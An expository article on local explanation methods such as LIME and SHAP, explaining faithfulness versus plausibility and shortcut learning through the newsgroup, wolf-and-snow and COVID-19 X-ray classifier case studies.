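# Why local explanations of a model can conflict with what experts expect

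## What a local explanation measures and what an expert expects

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model made one particular prediction, rather than how the model behaves overall. For a photograph, it may be a map of the regions that raised the model's score for "wolf". For a patient's record, it may be a short list of symptoms and test results, each with a weight. Researchers in explainable AI turned to local explanations because the most accurate models are often too complex for anyone, including their builders, to read directly.

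An expert usually has a domain expectation, which is a belief about what should and should not matter to a model's prediction. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical AI, gives two examples. A heat map for a pneumonia detector should mark the areas of lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of pneumonia, and a model of heart disease should give weight to blood pressure and cholesterol. An explanation can conflict with such an expectation even when the model does well on accuracy tests. The fault may then lie with the model, the data, the explanation or the expert. Working out which requires knowing something about how a model comes to make its predictions and what the explanation method computes from them.

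### Training, testing and shortcuts

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories. Its developers collect examples with known answers, set some aside, and run a training algorithm on the rest. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the training examples. The developers then run the trained model on the examples they set aside. The fraction it labels correctly is called the held-out accuracy. Measuring this helps detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new ones.

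Developers usually split a single collection at random into training and test data, so both parts come from the same cameras, hospitals or websites, and whatever accompanies the label in one part accompanies it in the other. Any pattern that the two parts share can therefore raise a model's test accuracy. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule, and a test set with the same arrangement cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes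 around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

Position in that task is a spurious correlation, an association in the data that has no meaningful connection to the task and may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on a spurious correlation. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never learned to use.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, sorts spurious correlations by where they come from. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so water in the background is some evidence of a waterbird even in a representative set of photographs. Others come from how the data was collected. If the only photographer who signed the pictures happened to photograph waterbirds, the signature predicts "waterbird" in that dataset and probably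 nowhere else. Held-out accuracy reveals neither kind, but a correlation that exists in the world keeps part of its predictive value when the model goes into use, while one that comes from data collection may lose all of it.

The survey gives several reasons why a model might learn the spurious pattern when a proper one is also available. The labels give the right answer but not the reasons for it. Training tends to favor the simpler rule. Sometimes the relevant features are also noisier than the spurious one, so the spurious pattern predicts better on that data and a model that avoids it will score worse.

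In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) produced this effect deliberately by pasting pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and adding a cue that correlated with the class of garment, such as a coloured square in the upper left corner. As they strengthened the correlation, their network did better on test pictures with the same correlation and worse on pictures where the cue was assigned at random. A developer with only the first test set would not have seen the decline.

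### LIME, step by step

One way to find out what a model relies on is to alter its input and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a systematic version of this called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME runs the model on inputs it generates and needs no access to the model's internals. It became one of the most common explanation methods, and more than 21,000 papers had cited the original by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

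LIME first divides the input into interpretable components, which are parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text, or superpixels (patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours) in a photograph. LIME then represents the original input as a row with a 1 for each component, where a 0 would mean that the component is missing. It does not matter here if the model itself uses quite different features.

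LIME then creates perturbed samples by switching off a random selection of components, which means deleting the words or greying out the patches. It runs the model on each sample and records the output. It does this many times; Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples per explanation in some experiments. The textbook chapter *LIME* shows the procedure on a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree rated as spam with probability 0.99. In the chapter's table of altered comments, the probability was 0.99 for every version that kept "channel!" and 0.17 for every version without it, whichever other words remained.

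The samples do not all count equally, because the explanation concerns one input and its surroundings. In the spam example the weight is the share of words kept, so a version that lacks one word of seven gets 0.86 and a version that lacks three gets 0.57. Ribeiro and colleagues used a function that falls off faster:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered one, D measures the distance between them, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight drops with distance.

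Last, LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple and readable model that imitates the complex one's outputs in this neighbourhood. It chooses the surrogate g, from some family G of readable models, that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The letter f stands for the model under study. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, there to keep the surrogate short enough to read. In the standard version L is a weighted squared error,

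L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the altered input z, and the sum runs over all the samples. G is the family of linear models, which add up one weight for each component present. Ω allows at most K non-zero weights: it is zero up to that limit and infinite beyond it. An exact search for the best K components would take too long, so LIME first picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares. Those weights are the explanation. For the spam comment, "channel!" received 6.18 and the other words shown received zero.

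The squared error compares g(z′), the surrogate's output, with f(z), the model's output. The formula includes neither the true label nor an expert's knowledge of spam, wolves or pneumonia. If a model classifies a husky as a wolf, LIME explains the prediction "wolf". A surrogate fitted to the true labels would be a second classifier, which might be informative about the data but would not explain the first. A close fit is therefore evidence about what the model does, but not about whether it should do it.

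### A worked example with two parts

Suppose a photograph has just two components, the snow and the animal. A hypothetical wolf detector scores the four possible versions of the picture as follows.

| Snow | Animal | Model's "wolf" score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.90 |
| present | greyed out | 0.80 | 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 |
| greyed out | present | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
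| greyed out | greyed out | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The surrogate is g = 0.10 + 0.70·snow + 0.10·animal. It matches the model in all four cases, so the error L is zero whatever weights LIME gives the samples. Taking away the snow costs the model 0.70 and taking away the animal costs it 0.10. A zoologist would reject this as a reason to call anything a wolf, and the explanation is nevertheless exactly right about the model. (Ribeiro and colleagues built a real classifier with this fault, using wolves and huskies.)

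The fit is perfect here because the two contributions add. Suppose a different detector needs both parts, and scores 0.90 for the full picture and 0.10 for the other three versions. No sum of separate contributions reproduces these scores. If all four versions count equally, the best linear surrogate is −0.10 + 0.40·snow + 0.40·animal, which is off by 0.20 on every version. If the versions missing one part count half as much as the full picture, and the version missing both counts a quarter as much, both coefficients rise to about 0.53, even though the model is the same.

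The chapter *LIME* names the choice of neighbourhood as the method's biggest problem for tabular data, and shows a simple curve where changing the kernel width reverses the explanation. Repeated runs on the same input can also disagree because each run draws new samples. Knab and colleagues list this instability among five recurrent faults. Some model behaviour can't be expressed through LIME's components at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain because the tone covers the whole photograph.

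Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read, each of which used at most ten words for any one text. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered to the classifiers. This result supports the method for simple models, but it may not hold for deep networks, where nobody has a list of the true features to compare against.

### Shapley values

Shapley values start from the same question and settle it by averaging. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time and noting how much each changes the prediction when it arrives. The change can depend on what came before, so one repeats this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all of them. For an input i among n inputs,

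φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, s is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the detector that needs both parts, the part added first contributes nothing and the part added second contributes 0.80, so each part averages 0.40 over the two orders. In the original snow detector, the order makes no difference, and the values are 0.70 for snow and 0.10 for the animal, the same as LIME's weights.

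Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped several explanation methods together and released SHAP, now the common software for computing Shapley values. They proved that, among methods that add up one contribution per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The contributions must sum to the actual prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also proved that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if its usual weights are replaced with a particular set. The theorem does not specify what should replace a missing input. Most models cannot run without one, so the software has to fill in something, and different choices give different values.

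LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, meaning they give every input feature an importance score. For an image, people usually draw the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The snow explanation was accurate about the model but unconvincing to a zoologist. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers kept confusing these two qualities and needed a separate word for each. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

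Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, constructed an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. They trained a linear classifier, whose weights fully describe it, on handwritten digits. Then they raised the weight on the top left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% because every digit's score rose equally. But the explanation fell from 100% to 0% on a common plausibility measure, which checks whether the most important pixel lies within a box around the digit. However, although the corner pixel contributes most to each score, it doesn't affect which digit wins, so someone who asked "why a 7 and not a 1?" would learn nothing from it. An explanation is faithful to a particular output, so it helps to specify which output is being explained.

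Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with systems in which a second component, trained on human-written justifications, writes a sentence to justify the classifier's decision. The component learns to write the kind of justification people write, but nothing ties its sentences to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a program that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this program than without it, because good-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would be false as a claim about the model. So even a measured benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful.

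From this they conclude that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness. A person who could see whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The tests have to involve the model itself, for example by erasing the words that the explanation ranks highest and checking that the prediction changes. They add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any readable account of a large model leaves something out.

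A second paper by the same two researchers, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and argues that plausibility is the wrong goal. The party giving an explanation may want to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision and has no interest in being persuaded, even when the decision is correct. Persuasion does the most harm when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation then makes a bad decision look sound.

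Their example is a film review by someone who found a history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. Suppose a classifier has one part that selects words and a second part that rates the review from those words alone. The classifier has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and rates this one negative for that reason. If the developers trained the selector to imitate the way people highlight words, it will tend to pass along "disappointed". The reader sees an understandable mistake, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the rating.

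In recent experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues on their clothing pictures, better-looking explanations were poor evidence of a better model. Some of their training methods pushed the network's saliency maps towards the garment, where a person would want them. These methods raised the share of importance inside the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed, which did not target the saliency maps, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made less difference to how the maps looked. In the setting with the strongest background cue, this second method improved both the network's accuracy and its reliance on the garment, while a measure of faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods they tried. The pictures were small and synthetic, and the researchers allow that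 guiding the saliency maps can help when the annotations have a sound causal basis.

The same worry is stronger for language models because they write their own explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

An explanation should be intelligible, but readers need not agree with it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for an explanation that people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case that seems to support this view. In what they call Trojan explanations, the selected words carry the answer through a hidden code, such as the number of commas among them. The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the decision used only those words, but a reader who studies their meaning learns nothing. That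 reader has misunderstood the explanation, which is different from disagreeing with it. A zoologist who rejects the snow coefficient does so because she understands it.

### Four questions about a conflict

If an expert reads an explanation correctly and finds it absurd, Wang and Wang would attribute the mismatch to the model and say that explanations are meant to expose such mismatches. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, is more cautious and allows that the explanation method may be at fault instead. Wang and Wang's position is safe for a linear classifier, whose weights are the model. For a LIME explanation of a deep network, it assumes that the explanation describes the network accurately, which needs to be checked. It seems better to consider each possibility separately.

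One can test whether an explanation describes the model by greying out the snow in a batch of photographs and checking whether the scores drop as the explanation implies. If they hardly change, the expert is disagreeing with a poor surrogate, and the model may be fine. The invented detector was built to pass this test, but its four scores don't establish anything else.

Checking whether the pattern is real in the data requires counting how often wolves and snow occur together in the training photographs. Even a real pattern may be meaningless. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the answer in both the training and validation data. Any model could find that correlation, but no doctor would want a diagnosis based on it.

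The pattern also has to hold where the model is used. Snow might be a good enough sign of a wolf for a camera in a northern forest with no dogs, but it would fail at a ski resort. Held-out accuracy cannot settle this, for the reasons above, so someone has to collect data from the intended place or somewhere similar. They also need to specify that place. Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that no correlation survives every possible change in the data, and that researchers who ask for patterns that "generalise" rarely specify to what.

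Whether an expert's expectation is right depends partly on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of sorting birds by habitat, where the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers used the word "spurious", and found that only 12 relied on the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the pattern fails on new data. Another 104 called it irrelevant to the task, 80 called it harmful, and 53 objected that a human would not use it (some papers gave several reasons). The last objection is the weakest of the four as a general rule, because developers of diagnostic software often hope to do better than doctors, and a model that may use only what doctors already use has less room to do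 so. An expert's surprise is a good reason to investigate a model, and the expert may learn something from the investigation.

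## A newsgroup classifier and a wolf detector with visible shortcuts

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, their examples included two classifiers that had learned the wrong thing. One sorted online messages about religion and did very well on held-out messages. The other distinguished wolves from huskies, and the researchers had deliberately trained it badly. In both cases, the explanation conflicted with what a sensible person would expect because the model was flawed.

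### Messages about religion

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by their words. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly.

LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same kind of headers, so a classifier could rely on the word without losing accuracy on the test.

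The word "Posting" alone can't explain the classifier's 94% accuracy. Labeling every post that contains it "atheism" would classify only about a fifth of the posts, so the classifier must have used other clues. When the headers were removed, it picked up the names of frequent posters, which would be just as useless on text from anywhere else.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject from web directories. They also removed many of the words that would not generalize and trained a second classifier on the remaining text.

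| Classifier | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier was only slightly better than guessing, which would get 50% of the web pages right. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on those pages.

Shortcuts explain only part of the fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. Web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in style and vocabulary, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points on them. Some of that loss may come from shortcuts that survived the cleaning, and some from relevant words that are rarer on web pages. Comparing the two classifiers gives safer evidence of the shortcuts' effect, because both were tested on the same pages.

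Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants used a simpler method, looking at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection, and noticed nothing seriously wrong. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise.

### Crowd workers choose a classifier and repair it

The researchers then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six posts, shown side by side for the original classifier and the cleaned one, with up to six words marked as important to each classifier. The workers then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

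The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers in each. The important words came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes words one at a time until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, a procedure that looks for posts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible without repeating each other. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in every version. They did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and better with submodular pick than with random posts.

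This task was easy because the clean explanation appeared next to the bad one. A developer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

A further experiment was closer to ordinary practice. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten words marked for the original classifier alone, and chose words to delete. The researchers trained a new classifier on each worker's choices and showed each new classifier to five more workers, which gave 50 classifiers, and a last round gave 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed and judged the words by their meaning, but accuracy on the web pages still improved. The three rounds took just under eleven minutes in total and removed about 200 words on average with submodular pick.

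The deletions helped because the workers correctly expected words like "Host" to be irrelevant to religion. They would presumably also have deleted a word that looked irrelevant but was predictive on new data. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happened, only that the deletions helped on balance.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the second case, Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image-recognition network Google had already trained, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer as features. They used these features to train a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability.

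Later accounts often describe the faulty model as Inception itself, which is a serious mistake because Inception was trained on a very large collection of images and the wolf detector on 20. The 2016 paper separately explains one of Inception's own predictions and describes it as reasonable. Inception had labeled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard.

On 60 more photographs, the wolf detector predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

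They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf, and its other eight predictions were correct. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Next, the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

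Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier; afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

The design limits what these numbers can show. Seventeen students did not trust the classifier even before they saw an explanation, and 12 had already thought of snow, probably because the two mistakes point to it. There was no control group that answered twice without explanations in between. Some of the change could therefore come from a second look at the pictures, or from the hint that a repeated question gives. There was also no sound classifier for comparison, so the experiment can't tell whether explanations lower trust in bad models or in models generally. And the researchers had planted a fault that is easy to see and name. (A later controlled experiment tested whether people find shortcuts that they don't know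 to look for.)

### What it means to hide the snow

The explanation itself also needs testing. LIME can delete a word from a post because a text classifier accepts shorter posts. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to hide a patch by painting over it. The 2016 paper describes greying the patches out, but LIME's default is to fill each patch with its own average colour, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* A patch of snow would then be filled with off-white, which may not hide the snow from the classifier.

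In *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph of a husky in snow and filled all but one of its patches, each with its own average colour. Inception still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. Their *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020) gives 83% for the intact picture. When they filled the same patches with black, the probability was 9% and the top prediction became "Siberian husky". LIME's explanation also changed, with the top two patches swapping places. Since snow filled with its own colour still looks like snow, Sokol and Flach doubt the 2016 conclusion that snow mattered.

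The snow detector example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose LIME hides the snow by replacing it with its average colour, and the detector responds almost as strongly to the resulting off-white mosaic as to real snow.

| Visible parts | Score, snow hidden with grey | Score, snow hidden with its average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Snow only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Animal only | 0.20 | 0.85 |
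| Neither | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| LIME's weight for snow | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| LIME's weight for the animal | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but with the off-white fill the animal becomes the more important part, and a zoologist would see nothing wrong with the explanation.

Garreau and Mardaoui derived a formula that gives the same result. If all samples count about equally, the weight of patch j is

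βⱼ = 2 · (E[f(x) | patch j visible] − E[f(x)])

where E is the average of the model's output over LIME's samples. When the snow is visible, the average score is 0.85 in either column. The average over all four versions is 0.50 with grey and 0.825 with off-white, so the weight is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 in one case and 2 × 0.025 = 0.05 in the other. A patch that matters a great deal can score close to zero if its replacement resembles it.

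Measuring the surrogate's error, the usual check, would not reveal this, because the surrogate 0.75 + 0.05·snow + 0.10·animal reproduces all four scores in the right-hand column exactly. The score with everything hidden is more informative. If a picture with no visible snow or animal still gets 0.75 for "wolf", the fill has not removed what the model was using.

This criticism weakens the 2016 result less than Sokol and Flach suggest. They tested Inception, not the small snow classifier. An off-white fill would also make snow look less important than it is, yet the 2016 explanation still marked the snow. The best evidence about that classifier comes from its predictions rather than from LIME. On 60 real, unaltered photographs, those predictions followed the presence of snow.

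A bachelor's thesis, van Busschbach's *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), rebuilt the experiment with a simpler classifier that worked on raw pixels. For a wolf photograph, the marked patches moved when the fill used to hide patches changed from grey to black, and moved a little with the random seed, but the bias towards snow was visible each time. For a husky without snow, every patch got a weight of zero. The classifier called the picture "husky" because it had no snow, and LIME has no component for something that is absent. Hiding patches with grey never added snow, so the classifier's output never changed.

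### Looking for a neutral way to hide things

Hiding part of a picture with black instead of average colour removes the content there, but the black itself can change a model's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares in photographs and gave the photographs to a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its predictions drifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a picture full of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

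They then ran LIME on the same network with eight fill colours. The patches ranked most important under one colour matched those under another barely more often than randomly chosen patches would. If an explanation changes with an arbitrary choice of colour, an expert who objects to it may be objecting to an effect of that choice.

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the type of network. A vision transformer handles an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out, so LIME doesn't have to fill in the missing areas. Training a ResNet on pictures with half the squares missing also made it much steadier. But if a developer retrains a model to explain it, the explanation describes the new model rather than the original.

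Another option is to fill the hidden patches with realistic content, which Agarwal and Nguyen generate with a second network in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). The resulting pictures look more natural, but a network that fills gaps based on their surroundings may well put snow back behind a husky standing in snow. The weight for snow would then be low for the same reason as with the off-white fill.

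The most recent proposal, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), corrects the model's outputs and leaves the picture and the model unchanged. It describes a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant areas are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. The correction is a linear formula, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full ones. For a model with two classes, the formula has only six adjustable numbers. On brain scans, it improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced, in that the top-ranked features alone better preserved the original prediction. The method takes little computation and works on models that a developer can't retrain, but strictly speaking, the explanation now describes the model plus its correction.

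### Comparing explanations with known answers

In a 2016 test, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that simple text classifiers relied on, but the test favored LIME in two ways. Words can be deleted from a text without putting anything in their place. The test also measured recall, which counts whether the right words appear in the list but not whether their weights are right.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) set a harder test, using models that are sums of separate parts, each taking one feature or a small group of features. The true contribution of each part to a prediction can therefore be calculated. They compared these contributions with those from LIME, SHAP and three other methods, and measured the error as cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions have the same proportions and 1 when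 they are unrelated.

On four real datasets, LIME's average error ranged from 0.062 for a small neural network trained on criminal-justice records to 0.949 for a different kind of model trained on credit data. SHAP's error never exceeded 0.049. On 2,000 artificial models, every method became less accurate as the number of features grew and as more of them interacted. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that methods that explain such transparent models poorly should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions.

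The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME. It calculates LIME's contribution for a feature by multiplying the surrogate's slope by the feature's value, but a local slope measures how the output changes near a point, not how much the feature contributes to it. For example, if a model includes the term x², the true contribution at x = 3 is 9. The slope there is 6, so a surrogate that matched the curve perfectly at that point would get 6 × 3 = 18 and be counted as wrong. The comparison favours SHAP, because Shapley values are almost exactly right by construction when a model is a sum of separate parts. The error figures are therefore good evidence that LIME's weights are not contributions in this sense, although many users read them that way, and weaker evidence that LIME misdescribes the model's local behaviour.

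### How a surrogate can be wrong about its model

There are clearer cases of misdescription, and they come from choices that LIME's user may not know anyone has made.

The choice of samples can change an explanation. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a random forest on six features from US census records and explained its predictions for 250 people, using surrogate models that imitate the forest. Some surrogates learned from real records of similar people, and others from the artificial records that LIME generates by default. The most important feature differed between the two kinds of surrogate in 90% of cases. On real records near the person in question, the surrogates trained on LIME's records had nearly three times the squared error in matching the forest's predictions. A detector of unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's records, compared with 10% of real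 ones. LIME's records were also more spread out, so the experiment does not separate the effect of unrealistic samples from the effect of their spread.

A smaller change is perhaps more worrying. When Burger shuffled the columns of the real records, which breaks the links between features such as marital status and age, the surrogates fitted the model as well as before, but the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when only a new sample was drawn. So two surrogates can imitate a model equally well and still give an expert different things to object to.

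LIME's unrealistic samples can also help a model's owner hide bias. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of teaching slides by SLDS LMU, describes a lender whose model discriminates by gender. The lender uses this model only for applications that look real, and sends any that look artificial to a second, unbiased model. Because LIME relies on artificial samples, its explanations mostly describe the unbiased model.

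Depending on the width of the neighbourhood, LIME can give zero weight to a feature the model uses. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME for tables of numbers and tried it on the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on two features. LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 with a kernel width of 1, but the second weight was zero when the width was 0.53.

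This happens because LIME sorts each feature into four bins and fits its line to whether a sample is in the same bin as the input, not to the feature's value. If a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one of its bins runs from 0 to about 0.67, with its midpoint at 0.34. LIME gives more weight to samples near the input, which moves the centre of the weighted samples from the mean towards the input. For an input at 0.43 and a width of 0.53, the centre lands at 0.43 / (1 + 0.53²) ≈ 0.34, the middle of the bin. The samples outside the bin then lie evenly on both sides of it, so their average is the same as the average inside. Being in the bin appears to make no difference, and the feature gets a weight of zero however much the model depends on it.

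Even when no feature disappears, a surrogate can fit well on average but poorly near the input it is meant to explain. In another of Burger's experiments, the surrogate's squared error close to that input was 0.109, about twice the 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood. Only 4% of the samples were that close, so they hardly affected the average. Burger had chosen inputs on the boundary between two classes, where a simple model has trouble imitating the original and people are most likely to want an explanation.

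Finally, an explanation limited to a few features can misstate the model's prediction or miss some of its faults. In an example from the SLDS LMU slides, a credit model gave one outcome a probability of 0.143. A linear surrogate with three features gave 0.283, nearly double. A surrogate with all nine features and curves instead of straight lines gave 0.148, but it was too complex to understand at a glance. The crowd workers who compared the newsgroup classifiers saw at most six words per post, which was enough to expose "Posting" but would not have been enough to rule out every such fault in a classifier.

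Several researchers have responded by replacing the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposes more flexible local models, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a kind of decision tree. Sokol and Flach's own method, LIMEtree, also fits a tree. A tree can exactly represent the earlier detector that needs both snow and an animal. These methods help when a linear model is too simple, but they would not have restored the snow's weight under the off-white fill, where the linear model already fitted perfectly.

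## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers and attempts to train shortcuts out

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. But they had taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and the X-rays of everyone else from another, accidentally creating an arrangement similar to the one Ribeiro and colleagues created on purpose when they put snow behind their wolves. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind to find out what the networks had learned.

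The team had to rebuild the classifiers because research groups usually publish instructions for training a model rather than the trained model. Training is partly random, so the same instructions can produce different models. The team therefore made a representative network, varied it, and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

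### Positive images from one place, negative images from another

The negative X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The positive ones came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the cropping or the lettering on the film, predicted the diagnosis. Nearly every image could carry some trace of its source, whereas only some of the newsgroup posts contained the word "Posting".

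For comparison, the team assembled a second collection from the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences. But the negative X-rays still came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues obtained these averages:

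| Training collection | AUC on held-out images from the same collection | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model's advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. The Valencia model's fell even more, although its training images came from more similar sources.

The Valencia images may have been harder to classify, which could explain the fall without shortcuts. X-rays that appear in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while many infected people have normal-looking lungs. To check this, the team relabelled the Valencia images so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models, which some researchers had thought less prone to shortcuts, did no better.

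### Saliency maps, generated images and edits by hand

The team made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a method that gradually blends a reference X-ray into the one under study and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers (letters showing the patient's left or right side) or arrows added for publication. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

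They also generated counterfactual images, which are pictures altered so that the model's answer changes. They trained a pair of image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

The generators learned the differences between two sets of images without any information about the classifiers, so the classifiers might not have used some of those differences. The team therefore gave the altered images to the classifiers, which typically switched to the opposite diagnosis. The alterations must have included features the classifiers relied on, but this test doesn't separate the effect of changes to the lungs from the effect of changes to the markers.

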